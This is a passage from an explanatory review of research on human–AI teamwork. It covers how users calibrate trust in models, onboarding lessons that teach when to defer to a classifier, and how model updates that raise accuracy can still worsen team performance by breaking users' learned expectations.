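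What a user learns from a model's answers may also be true of only that model. When a model lacks the answer to a question, it can decline or guess. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that most leading models rarely decline, so they answer more questions but make more mistakes. A user who has learned to trust a model that declines may be wrong to trust one that guesses.

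Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and either decline the other 40 or answer them wrongly. The first answers 5% of those 40, so it gives 62 answers, of which 2 are wrong. Its users will learn that its answers are nearly always right. The second answers 60% of the 40, so it gives 84 answers, of which 24 are wrong. Someone who moves from the first model to the second and trusts its answers just as much will accept many wrong ones, although both models answer the same number of questions correctly.

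### What experience and stated confidence can do

People can still learn a lot when they see how well a model has done. Two-thirds of the participants in the trivia experiment saw the scores after each set of questions. They adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Some of the initial bias remained after 16 sets, when participants with a high-scoring partner still rated an AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person. Participants had to learn only how many questions their partner would get right, not which ones.

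A model that stated its confidence reliably would spare users some of this work, because they could see which answers were doubtful without having to know why. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models state that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, and people adjusted their own confidence to match. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's real confidence, people's estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

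Their own answers did not improve. They knew too little about the subjects to find the right answer once they doubted the model's. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who rejected the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A warning is more useful to someone who can look up the answer, as CAJA players could with the compute button, or ask a colleague.

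Warnings can be calibrated without being useful. A model that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80% confident" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell which answers to check. Its confidence also has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reports that AUCs for separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5%.

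*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that developers should make calibration a main goal of training and testing. It adds that the usual measures, designed for classifiers, miss much of what matters when a model works on its own and has to decide whether to act, check its work or ask for help. In the meantime, a model could mark its doubtful answers as doubtful instead of withholding them. Users would then have to check many answers that turn out to be right, which is worth doing only when checking an answer takes less effort than working it out from scratch.

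## Teaching users when to rely on the model

Losing money taught CAJA players where Marvin failed. *Onboarding* means teaching users, before or during use, where a model is and isn't reliable, so that they make fewer mistakes about when to rely on it in real cases. Somebody first has to find out where the model fails, decide which failures are worth teaching, and describe them in a way users can remember.

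### What pathologists wanted to know

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know at the outset what the model was good and bad at, what its developers had designed it to optimise, and what its "subjective point-of-view" was. They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion, such as the standards a colleague applies and how well these fit their own.

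Knowing a model's design objective can help a pathologist anticipate its errors. If the developers wanted it to miss as few cancers as possible, it will probably raise more false alarms, so she can be more sceptical when it flags a borderline sample. Interviews can establish that pathologists want this information, but not that it improves their diagnoses. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah interviewed 12 health professionals and four students for *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI* (2024), and still saw a lack of understanding of how to introduce AI to people without a technical background.

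### Choosing the lessons

A hospital can't show a new user every case on which its classifier fails, so it has to choose. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, treat the choice as a mathematical problem, which requires an assumption about how people learn from examples. They assume that a user starts with a habit, such as relying on the AI whenever she is unsure. Each lesson then gives her one example, a decision ("use the AI" or "decide yourself") and a radius, which sets how similar a new case has to be for the lesson to apply. Her decision on a case $z$ is

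$$r(z) = \begin{cases} \text{the vote of the lessons that apply to } z, & \text{if there are any} \\ g_0(z), & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $g_0$ is her original habit and lessons about more similar cases get more weight in the vote. The researchers took the idea from psychological work suggesting that people make decisions by recalling similar experiences.

Their algorithm needs a set of cases with known answers and an estimate of how often the user and the AI each get such cases wrong. The right decision on a case is to use the AI if its expected loss is no greater than the user's. The algorithm simulates a user who has had no lessons, tries every possible lesson with every possible radius, and keeps the one that reduces her loss the most. It then adds the lesson that helps most given those already chosen, and repeats this step until it has as many lessons as the user has time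 for. Such a method is called *greedy* because it takes the largest immediate gain at each step and never revisits earlier choices.

Suppose a doctor accepts every recommendation from a classifier, and it is wrong about ten patients she would have judged correctly herself. There is time to teach her two lessons. Five of the patients have diabetes and the other five have kidney disease. Six are over 80, three in each group.

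| Lesson: decide yourself if the patient | Errors it prevents if taught first | Errors it prevents after the lesson on age |
|---|---|---|
| is over 80 | 6 | – |
| has diabetes | 5 | 2 |
| has kidney disease | 5 | 2 |

The greedy method picks the lesson on age and then one of the others, and together these prevent 8 of the 10 errors. The lessons on diabetes and kidney disease would together have prevented all 10.

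Greedy choice can't do much worse than this, because a lesson never helps more after other lessons than it would have helped before them. Mathematicians call this property of diminishing returns *submodularity*. Suppose there is time for $m$ lessons and the best possible set would prevent some number of errors more than the lessons chosen so far. Adding the whole of the best set would close that gap, so at least one of its $m$ lessons must close $1/m$ of it. The greedy method picks the most useful lesson available, so it closes at least as much. After $m$ steps, no more than $(1-1/m)^m$ of the original gap is left, which is a quarter for two lessons and always less than $1/e$, or about 37%. In terms of the user's loss $L$,

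$$L(\text{greedy}) \le \left(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\right) L(\text{best}) + \tfrac{1}{e}\, L(\text{no lessons}).$$

The guarantee holds only if the same decision is right for every case within a lesson's radius. If the lesson on age also covered patients for whom the classifier was right and the doctor wrong, it would cause some errors while preventing others. The guarantee also assumes that the user learns exactly as the researchers' model describes.

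In a simulation with pictures of ten kinds of object, four lessons raised a user's accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, and ten more added only 0.2 points. Another simulation tested what information about the user the algorithm needs to choose lessons. The simulated user was more accurate than the AI but relied on it too much, so she started 16.7 points below what perfect reliance would have achieved. Thirty lessons reduced the gap to 6.4 points when the algorithm had full information and to 6.9 when it had no information about her habits. Without information about where she tended to err, the gap was still 13.5 points. A list of the AI's failures is therefore not enough to choose good lessons, because it doesn't show whether the user would do better.

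### Nine lessons for crowd workers

Mozannar and colleagues then taught real people. They recruited 150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to answer questions about passages from Wikipedia, with help from a simulated AI. The questions covered 11 topics, such as music, politics and soccer, and the AI was always right on some and always wrong on the others.

Fifty workers had nine lessons each. In each lesson, the worker answered a question or let the AI answer it, then learned the correct answer and the AI's answer. She saw two contrasting examples that marked out the region and a list of the region's most typical words. Finally, she wrote a rule in her own words, which stayed on the screen while she answered 15 test questions, eight of which the AI got wrong.

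Only 25 of the 50 workers wrote the right rules. Another 14 looked at the wrong feature, such as the type of question, or wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow. One wrote that the AI was good at "people" when the topic was musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. The CAJA players had also formed over-fitted and over-generalised models, but here an algorithm had picked the examples to make the pattern clear. Another 50 workers had lessons that highlighted the most influential words but didn't mark out a region, and only 14 of them found the right rules.

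The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct one. Workers with lessons averaged 58.2 and those without averaged 57.6. The comparison somewhat favors the workers without lessons, because only they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

Among the taught workers, those with the right rules averaged 62.8 and the rest 53.5. The rules may not have caused this difference, since a careful reader is likely to write better rules and also to answer more questions correctly. The detailed scores support this explanation. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 questions, so handing it questions at random would give a score of about 47 on them. Workers with the right rules on the screen scored 53 on the questions they handed over, so they often used the AI on topics where they had noted that it was bad. On the questions they answered themselves,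 they scored 74, while the others scored 61.

The algorithm chose these nine lessons without any information about the workers' habits or abilities. In the simulations, results suffered most when the algorithm lacked information about where the user made mistakes.

### Writing the rule for the user

Half the workers had failed to work out the rule from the examples, so the obvious next step was to tell them what it was. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents IntegrAI, a system that finds the rules and puts them into words.

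It starts from records of people doing the task alone and with the AI, which show both where people err and when they already rely on it. It turns each case into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together, and searches for regions in which people would do better if they changed their habit. For a region $N$, the gain from a rule is

$$G(N) = \sum_{i \in N} \left( \text{loss from the habit}_i - \text{loss from the rule}_i \right).$$

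A region has to be large enough to be worth remembering and small enough to be specific, and most cases in it should call for the same decision.

A language model then describes the region using captions of 15 cases inside it and 5 outside. The system finds the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst, adds both to the examples, and prompts the model for a better description. In one illustration, the region contained pictures of empty highways at night. The first description left out the emptiness, because captions don't mention the absence of cars. After the system found a picture that resembled the description but showed a city street full of cars, the model's new description mentioned uncongested roads.

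The user gets the rules as a series of lessons. In each one, she judges an example with the AI's answer in view and learns whether she and the AI were right. She then reads the description of the region and the advice to use or ignore the AI there. She also sees how accurate people and the AI are in that region, and can browse more examples. At the end she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks, with about 50 people in each condition. In one, participants decided whether a blurred picture of a road contained a traffic light, with help from an object-detection model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test covering 57 subjects. GPT-3.5 gave them answers and one-sentence explanations. Some participants also got advice during the test to use or ignore the AI whenever a case fell into one of the regions.

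| | Traffic lights | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Together, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Together, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Together, recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Together, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 points and made the team more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. Participants also took less time per picture, 5.9 seconds instead of 7.8. They pressed the button that adopts the AI's answer for 25.5% of the pictures, up from 16.5%. Greater use of the AI can't explain the gain by itself, because the AI was no more accurate than the participants. They must have become better at choosing when to use it, or at judging the pictures.

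It is less clear whether the rules described the AI's real strengths and weaknesses. The researchers also tested IntegrAI on simulated data in which they had planted the regions themselves. On the road pictures, the regions it found matched the planted ones with a score of 0.02, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Adding recommendations to the lessons did not help. Participants who got both the lessons and the recommendations pressed the button for two-thirds of the pictures, and their accuracy was close to the AI's.

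### Why the lessons failed on exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues give two reasons why the lessons did not help on MMLU. GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than the participants, and its explanations often indicated uncertainty. For example, some stated that the question lacked the information needed to answer it.

Improvement was still possible despite the difference in accuracy. GPT-3.5 was wrong on about 27% of the questions. A participant who knew exactly which ones could have guessed among the other three answers on those questions and scored about 82% overall. But the lessons taught rules about kinds of question, and such rules help only where people do better than the model. If GPT-3.5 gets 60% of the questions right in one of its weak subjects, someone who would get 50% right should still follow it.

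Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They point out that a user may correctly distrust the model and still get the question wrong, in which case the team's accuracy doesn't reflect what she has learned. Teaching improved people's predictions of whether the model would succeed or fail, although it had shown no effect on team accuracy. So people can learn when the model is likely to fail even if they don't know enough about the task to give a better answer. Participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had the same difficulty when they doubted a model's answer but couldn't find a better one.

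The evidence on explanations is mixed. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), as summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), found that explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained an inconsistency. An answer followed by a statement that nobody could answer the question is obviously inconsistent, so participants in Mozannar and colleagues' experiment could probably spot some of GPT-3.5's errors without lessons. That experiment had no group that saw the answers without explanations, so it can't show how much this mattered.

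The lessons themselves may also have been poor. Stringham and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could rediscover failure patterns already known from a dataset's labels, and had another AI model score the results. On the mathematics questions in MMLU, IntegrAI scored 2.4. A much simpler method, which gave a language model all the wrongly answered questions and asked what they had in common, scored 4.5. Mozannar and colleagues had given IntegrAI the names of the questions' subjects, so the descriptions in their experiment may have been better.

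### Labels on the difficult cases

Users don't have to memorise a rule if it appears next to the cases it applies to. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call a rule shown this way a *behaviour description*. It states how the AI performs on a certain type of case, for example that a spam filter wrongly flags 53% of marketing emails. They recommend that descriptions be short, cover only common or serious failures, and help the user decide both whether to override the AI and what to answer instead.

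They tested the idea with 225 crowd workers on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. On each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the AI's answers with descriptions of its behaviour. Everyone judged 30 cases. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 cases in one problem group and 1 of 5 in another. The descriptions gave the AI's accuracy on the ten problem cases.

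People who had the AI and the descriptions were about 14 points more accurate than people working alone on the reviews, and about 8 points more accurate on the birds. On the birds, they also did better than the AI alone. On the satellite images, people were right about 90% of the time without any help, and the descriptions made no difference. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that descriptions can significantly improve a team's accuracy. But isolating the effect of the descriptions requires comparing people who had the AI with and without them, and that overall difference was not significant on either the reviews or the birds.

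The clearest evidence for describing an AI's errors to users comes from a bird identification task. People working alone could tell a red-bellied woodpecker from a red-headed one. Those who saw the AI's mostly wrong answers did significantly worse, but those who also read that the AI confused the two species did well. They knew from the description which alternative to consider, and they could check it by looking at the bird.

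The descriptions of the reviews were less useful. Participants learned that the AI was right about only 20% of reviews like the one in front of them, but they could not tell from reading the review whether it was fake. Since there were only two possible answers, they could have been right 80% of the time by giving the opposite of the AI's answer. Their accuracy on these reviews did not improve significantly, so most evidently did not do this. An instruction to reverse the AI's answer might have worked better than a percentage.

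On the reviews, most of the benefit came from the ordinary cases, which had no description. On these cases, people were roughly 14 points more accurate with the AI than without it, and roughly 21 points more accurate when the AI came with descriptions. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that an AI seems more dependable once its errors are confined to known groups. This helps users only if the list of failures is fairly complete. If the developers have missed a group, users may trust the AI on it more than they would have without any descriptions.

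Participants did not rate the AI as more trustworthy or helpful when they had descriptions, and they were no more willing to use it again. Asking users whether they trust a system is therefore a poor way to find out whether onboarding has changed how they use it.

In the tasks so far, each case stays the same until the user decides. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) extends the finding to operators who control a process while it changes.

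### Telling, showing and practising

A developer can tell users where the model fails, show them examples, or let them practise with feedback. The traffic-light lessons combined all three, but another group in that experiment helps separate their effects. Its members practised on examples and learned whether they and the AI had been right, but never saw a description of a region. They reached 80.4%, compared with 82.6% for the full lessons and 77.2% for no lessons.

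Practice with feedback may have produced much of the lessons' benefit. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the gain was more than familiarity with the task, because only the full lessons did significantly better than no lessons. But the two kinds of lesson differed by 2.2 points, only slightly more than the standard error of the difference (about 1.9), and the examples also came from regions that a different algorithm had found.

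Telling users where the model fails takes the least effort and works at once. In Cabrera and colleagues' bird and satellite tasks, people given descriptions of the failures were more accurate from the start than people who had to notice them for themselves. But users have to be able to recognise the cases described. Everyone in the traffic-light experiment, including those without lessons, had read a card saying that the AI was right on 62% of pictures with one to four traffic lights and 86% of pictures with none. Participants couldn't apply these figures directly, because their task was to decide whether a picture contained a traffic light. General figures may also lose influence with experience. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag cite an experiment in which an AI's stated accuracy affected people's trust much less once they had seen the AI at work.

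Examples are more concrete, but users have to work out how far each one generalises, and half of the workers given nine lessons got this wrong. Those who got it right often failed to apply what they had learned. Practice with feedback might help with this, because users make the decisions themselves and see the consequences.

Practice seems to be better at reducing trust than at building it. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people relied heavily on a chatbot in the first conversations. Their reliance fell if it was wrong but did not grow much if it was right. In one experiment, they followed chatbots 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. Practice with feedback therefore suits people who start out too trusting. It might do less for people like the radiologists reading knee scans, who relied on the AI too little. Behaviour descriptions look more promising for them, because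 they increased reliance on the ordinary cases.

Practice on randomly chosen cases would teach users little about a very accurate model, so somebody has to pick out the failures. But a user who has just seen nine lessons full of mistakes may conclude that the model is bad at everything, so she also needs to know its overall accuracy. Whoever chooses the examples has a good deal of power. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag warn that an AI's owner could use the same method with fabricated predictions to teach workers to rely on the AI wherever the owner wanted.

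### When there is little left to teach

All these methods assume that the failures have a pattern. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures of whether a pattern is worth teaching:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{errors that fit the pattern}}{\text{all errors}}, \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{errors that fit the pattern}}{\text{right answers that fit the pattern}}.$$

A pattern with low coverage prevents few errors even if users learn it perfectly, and one with a low error ratio leads them to reject many correct answers. For example, "difficult problems" might cover nearly all of a model's errors and still be useless as a warning. The researchers set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, which means the model gets one in three matching questions wrong, but add that a much lower ratio could justify a warning in medicine.

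They applied this test to 4,900 school mathematics problems with labels for 49 skills. For GPT-3.5, five skills qualified, and together they covered 37.6% of its errors. For the more capable GPT-4o, only one skill qualified, and it covered 11.2% of the errors. A user who learned that one pattern, and never made a mistake on such problems herself, would avoid about one in nine of the model's errors. The labels may miss other patterns, but users of a better model probably gain less from a short list of warnings.

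Such a list can quickly go out of date. By the same figures, at least four of the five warnings that a GPT-3.5 user might have learned would no longer meet the standard after a switch to GPT-4o. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that developers issue new descriptions with each new version, though users would then have to unlearn the old rules as well as learn the new ones.

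## An update that made the AI better and the team worse

To show how an update can go wrong, Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a classifier to predict which patients will return to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a classifier that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may keep trusting it on elderly patients and make wrong decisions about some of them.

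Suppose, with invented numbers, that the doctor sees 1,000 patients. The old classifier is wrong about 50 of them, all younger patients. She checks its advice on younger patients carefully and catches 40 of the errors. The new classifier is wrong about only 20 patients, but they are all elderly, and she always accepts its advice on elderly patients. Her wrong decisions rise from 10 to 20 because she still relies on what she learned about the old classifier's errors. A colleague who had learned nothing about those errors and accepts every recommendation would go from 50 wrong decisions to 20.

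### Compatible with one user, or with all of them

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if other programs that relied on the old version still work with the new one. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to people. Let $m(x)$ be true if a user trusts the AI on input $x$, and let $A(x,u)$ be true if $u$ is the right action for that input. An update from model $h_1$ to model $h_2$ is *locally compatible* with this user if

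$$\forall x:\ [\,m(x) \wedge A(x,h_1(x))\,] \Rightarrow A(x,h_2(x)).$$

In words, wherever she trusts the AI and the old model was right, the new model is right too. A *globally compatible* update meets a stricter condition that leaves her trust out:

$$\forall x:\ A(x,h_1(x)) \Rightarrow A(x,h_2(x)).$$

The new model then has to be right wherever the old one was, whether or not anyone trusted it there.

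Suppose an update adds errors only on patients with kidney disease. The update is locally compatible with a doctor who always decides those cases herself, but not with a colleague who has learned to accept the classifier's advice on them. A globally compatible update would be safe for both. Bansal and colleagues point out that a developer with many users may find it too difficult to track which advice each of them trusts, or to give them different versions. Global compatibility is a stricter requirement than any one user needs, but the developer can test for it without knowing anything about the users.

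Few updates meet the global condition, so the researchers also measure how close an update comes. Their *compatibility score* is the share of inputs the old model got right that the new model also gets right. In the invented example, the score is 930 out of 950, or about 98%, but the other 20 patients, whom the new model gets wrong, all belong to the group the doctor had stopped checking. The score counts all new errors equally, so a high score can't rule out serious harm to a particular user.

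### What happened at round 75

Bansal and colleagues used CAJA, the assembly-line game in which players accept Marvin's answer or pay to compute the right one, to test the effect of updates. This time each player judged 150 objects. For the first 75, Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a rule with two features, such as "blue and square". Then the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time.

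For one group of players, the error rule stayed the same. Marvin can still improve under an unchanged rule if fewer of the objects fit it, or if Marvin gets some of those objects right. For another group, the rule narrowed, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so Marvin made no new errors. For the remaining players, a new rule made Marvin err on objects it had previously judged correctly. Both this rule and the narrowed one had three features, so the number of features to learn can't explain any difference between the last two groups.

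Scores rose in the first half of the game as players learned the original rule, then levelled off. After the update, the players who faced new errors did worse at first, but their scores recovered as they learned the new rule, then levelled off again. Bansal and colleagues conclude that these players would have been better off with the old, less accurate Marvin, and that the compatible updates improved the team's results.

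Both conclusions compare the players with a "no update" line that the researchers extrapolated, since no group played all 150 rounds with the old Marvin. If players would have kept improving after round 75, the true line would be higher, which would make the incompatible update look even worse and the compatible ones less helpful. If they would have grown tired or careless, it would be lower. A flat line is a reasonable guess because performance had levelled off before the update. The difference between compatible and incompatible updates is better supported because the researchers measured it directly.

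### One wrong answer in eighty

The game's payoffs, 4 cents for accepting a right answer and a loss of 16 for accepting a wrong one, explain why a better Marvin could so easily leave players worse off. A player who knows the error boundary perfectly earns 3.2 cents per object before the update and $0.85 \times 4 = 3.4$ cents after it. The update is therefore worth 0.2 cents per object to her. One wrong answer that she would otherwise have avoided costs 16 cents, as much as the update is worth over

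$$\frac{16}{0.2} = 80 \text{ objects.}$$

When Marvin changed, 75 objects were left, so even a perfect player could gain only 15 cents on average. One more wrong acceptance would lose the player more than that.

Players could hardly avoid some loss with these payoffs and so few rounds left. The only way to discover that Marvin had begun to fail on an object they trusted it with was to accept a wrong answer or happen to compute an object they thought was safe. In a longer game, a player who accepted five wrong answers while relearning would have made up the loss after 400 objects, as long as Marvin did not change again.

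The damage also depends on how long a player keeps using her old rule. Suppose 100 objects include 20 blue squares, 15 of them small, and 15 small red circles. She has learned to compute the answer herself for blue squares and accept the AI's answer for everything else.

| What Marvin gets wrong | Earnings if she keeps her old rule | Earnings if she knows the new one |
|---|---|---|
| All blue squares (no update) | $3.20 | $3.20 |
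| Small blue squares (compatible) | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| Small red circles (incompatible) | $0.20 | $3.40 |

After the incompatible update, she computes 20 blue squares herself, although Marvin now gets them right, and accepts 15 wrong answers about red circles. After the compatible one, her old rule still works, but she gains nothing from Marvin's improvement until she notices that it can now judge large blue squares.

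### Updates that nobody announces

CAJA's players saw right away when a decision had cost them money. Changes in a real product can be obvious or harder to notice. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) describe a Tesla driver who had to take over to avoid a crash when the car swerved towards the median of a highway after a software update in 2023. The researchers wanted to know what happens when an update is less dramatic and nobody mentions it.

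Researchers asked 252 people to identify soldiers in portraits from the American Civil War. In each of eight searches, a face recognition model returned a ranked list of similar faces, and participants looked for other photographs of the same person. The researchers chose at random between a model from 2017 and one from 2021. On these photographs, the new model found 76% of the correct matches and the old one 54%. The new model also returned about 20 faces per search, instead of 378.

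After each search, participants said whether they thought the model had changed since the previous one. They were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of those where it had not. The screen showed the number of results from both searches, but neither this nor the waiting time significantly affected their answers. They based their answers mainly on how accurate the model had seemed. Since nearly every search used a different portrait, an easy face followed by a hard one could look like a change of model.

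Participants nevertheless responded to the better model without recognising it. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated its accuracy at 34 on average, compared with 18 for the old one. They also spent about 17 seconds less on each search.

Mohanty and colleagues describe the improvement in the team's results as minimal. When the list contained at least one correct match, participants picked out 63% of the matches with the new model and 56% with the old one. The share of their chosen matches that were correct stayed at about 81%. But these figures leave out matches that the model never put on the list. Multiplying the model's share by the participants' share gives a rough estimate for the whole task:

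$$0.54 \times 0.56 \approx 30\% \quad\text{(old)}, \qquad 0.76 \times 0.63 \approx 48\% \quad\text{(new)}.$$

By this estimate, the team found many more of the matches after all. Most of the gain came from the model, which showed people more of the right faces.

The experiment does not contradict the drop in CAJA. The model could change at any search, so participants never had a stable version to learn. They could also check for mistakes without having learned the model, by comparing any suggested face side by side with the original.

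In a second study, ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such portraits, could switch between the old model and one labelled "new". The researchers told them nothing else about the new model. Over two weeks, the users preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. They had to guess how the models differed, and their theories contradicted each other. One believed that the new model could read words tagged on the photographs. Some found the old model slower, although both took the same time.

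### When the reasons change but the answers do not

An update can also change the explanations that come with an AI's advice. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) separated this effect from that of changes in the advice itself. Participants made 30 decisions with an AI that highlighted the two features that contributed most to each prediction. After 15 decisions, the researchers announced an update. Every group then saw the same predictions, but for some groups the highlighted features were very different from those the old model would have highlighted.

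In one experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, which most of them presumably knew little about. Different explanations had no reliable effect on their trust in the AI, their satisfaction with it or how often their final answer matched its prediction. In two other experiments, each with about 400 people, participants predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. Some saw the explanations become more sensible, citing features such as credit score and income instead of the borrower's state or the month of the loan, and their trust and satisfaction rose. Both fell when the explanations changed in the opposite direction. Neither change reliably affected how often participants followed the advice.

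Here too, people's opinions of an AI poorly predicted how they used it. But Wang and Yin gave participants little reason to change their behavior, because every group saw the same predictions and nobody learned whether the predictions were correct. A developer therefore can't tell from this result how users will react when the advice itself gets better or worse.

Wang and Yin also found that, among participants who had understood the old model's explanations, those who noticed a bigger change tended to think the new model was more accurate. They suspect that people expect updates to be improvements and take a bigger change to mean a bigger improvement. A user who thinks this way may check the model's output less carefully after a big change, when she most needs to check it.

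Not all participants had formed a clear mental model of the AI that an update could disrupt. The first 15 decisions repeated the same three patterns, and participants then answered a question about what the AI would predict in each. Only 27% to 29% of participants in each experiment answered all three correctly. An update may therefore disrupt a small group of attentive users while the rest hardly notice.

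### Two identical patients and two different answers

In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, the philosopher Joshua Hatherley (2025) calls the difficulty of understanding such changes *update opacity*. He defines it as occurring when even experts can't say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input.

In his example, a doctor enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and receives a diagnosis. After an update, she enters the details of a second patient whose symptoms and history are the same in every relevant respect, and the system gives a different diagnosis. The new diagnosis may correct an old mistake or introduce a new one. She can't assume the latest version is right, because a model that is better overall can still be worse for this kind of patient. She could face the same problem without waiting for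 an update if she works at two hospitals that update their copies of the system separately.

Ordinary explanations of AI predictions don't resolve this, because they describe only the current version. The doctor needs to know why the old and new versions gave different predictions. Hatherley calls an explanation of this difference a *bi-factual explanation*, since it compares two predictions the system actually made. He notes that researchers have paid little attention to how to produce them. Such explanations would probably also share a weakness of existing methods, which approximate a model's reasoning and can make a wrong answer look convincing.

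A consultant's advice may also change from one year to the next, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley agrees that this can cause trouble, and mentions the confusion among health workers when rules on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But a doctor can ask a colleague what changed her mind. Hatherley adds that small changes to a model can alter its behaviour drastically, and that one model can affect far more decisions than one consultant.

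Hatherley also argues that update opacity makes relearning slower. This is plausible, but CAJA suggests that users can relearn without knowing the reasons for an AI's errors. Marvin never explained its errors, before or after the update, and players learned the new rule from the outcomes. To decide when to accept advice, the doctor mainly needs to know *where* the new classifier fails. Knowing *why* would help her most with a patient unlike any she has seen, or when she rarely finds out whether the advice was right.

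### Why not teach the users again?

If the doctor's only problem is that she doesn't know about the new errors, the hospital could tell her to check the advice on elderly patients. That warning alone would prevent most of the harm in the readmission example. Bansal and colleagues accept that retraining users can be a useful addition to compatible updates, but they give three reasons why it is often impractical.

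First, developers may update a model often, and each round of retraining takes up busy experts' time. In CAJA, workers earned about $20 an hour on average, so a five-minute lesson would have taken up $1.67 worth of their time. With the better Marvin, a player would have gained 0.2 cents per object, so it would have taken more than 800 objects to make up for the lesson. A hospital might accept retraining once a year, but retraining every week would be hard to justify.

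Secondly, an update can change a classifier's behaviour in arbitrary ways, so the user may have many changes to learn. The readmission example is unusually simple because all the new errors fall on one group that the doctor can recognise. If the 20 errors were scattered among patients with nothing obvious in common, no short warning would cover them.

The last reason is that somebody has to write the lesson. Bansal and colleagues argued in 2019 that it is often impossible to compute an understandable summary of the changes. This objection is weaker now that systems such as IntegrAI can find groups of failures and describe them in words, although their descriptions are often inaccurate. A developer can also make a simpler summary by running both versions on the same cases and listing those where the answers differ. In the invented example, the list would contain 70 of the 1,000 patients: the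 50 that the old classifier got wrong and the 20 that the new one gets wrong. The developer wouldn't need to know the right answers to make the list. Experts would still have to work out which version was right about each patient, but only for 70 patients instead of 1,000.

An experiment with a simple computer game supports showing users the differences. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct the moves of an AI agent that collected coloured balls and tried to avoid lava. The agent changed after each of five rounds of corrections, and the researchers warned participants that an update could make it better or worse. Most participants then watched the old and new versions play side by side and chose which to keep.

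Some participants saw both versions on the board where they had made their corrections. When an update had made the agent worse across a range of boards, they correctly chose the old version only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. Others watched a board on which the two versions' scores differed as much as possible, and they chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The familiar board was misleading because an agent can improve there and get worse elsewhere. Participants didn't notice this and were about equally satisfied with both kinds of demonstration.

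The method would be harder to use outside a game. Solomon and colleagues could find the most revealing board because they had a score for every version on every board, but hospitals often have no agreed right answer to score against. The study's participants also had an easier task than the doctor, because they only had to decide which version was better overall. She has to learn which of the new version's recommendations to reject.

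The easiest way to reteach users is to give them a written notice. Hatherley discusses *update cards*, which would list changes in a model's accuracy, limitations and error boundary after each update. He doubts that developers could maintain them for a system that changes every other day. He also thinks that general information would do little to help a doctor interpret a surprising answer about one patient, and that more to read might overload her. A card that named a group of patients would avoid the problem of being too general. "Accuracy has risen from 95% to 98%" would be true of the doctor's new classifier, but reading it could make her less careful. If the card read "less reliable on patients over 75", she would know to take more care with those patients.

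Without a lesson, users have to relearn from experience, and the participants studied by Biswas and colleagues often left their expectations unchanged unless a result surprised them. After an incompatible update, an error in an area users trust should surprise them, but only once they find out it was an error. The doctor may accept the same kind of bad advice many times before she does.

### When compatibility matters less

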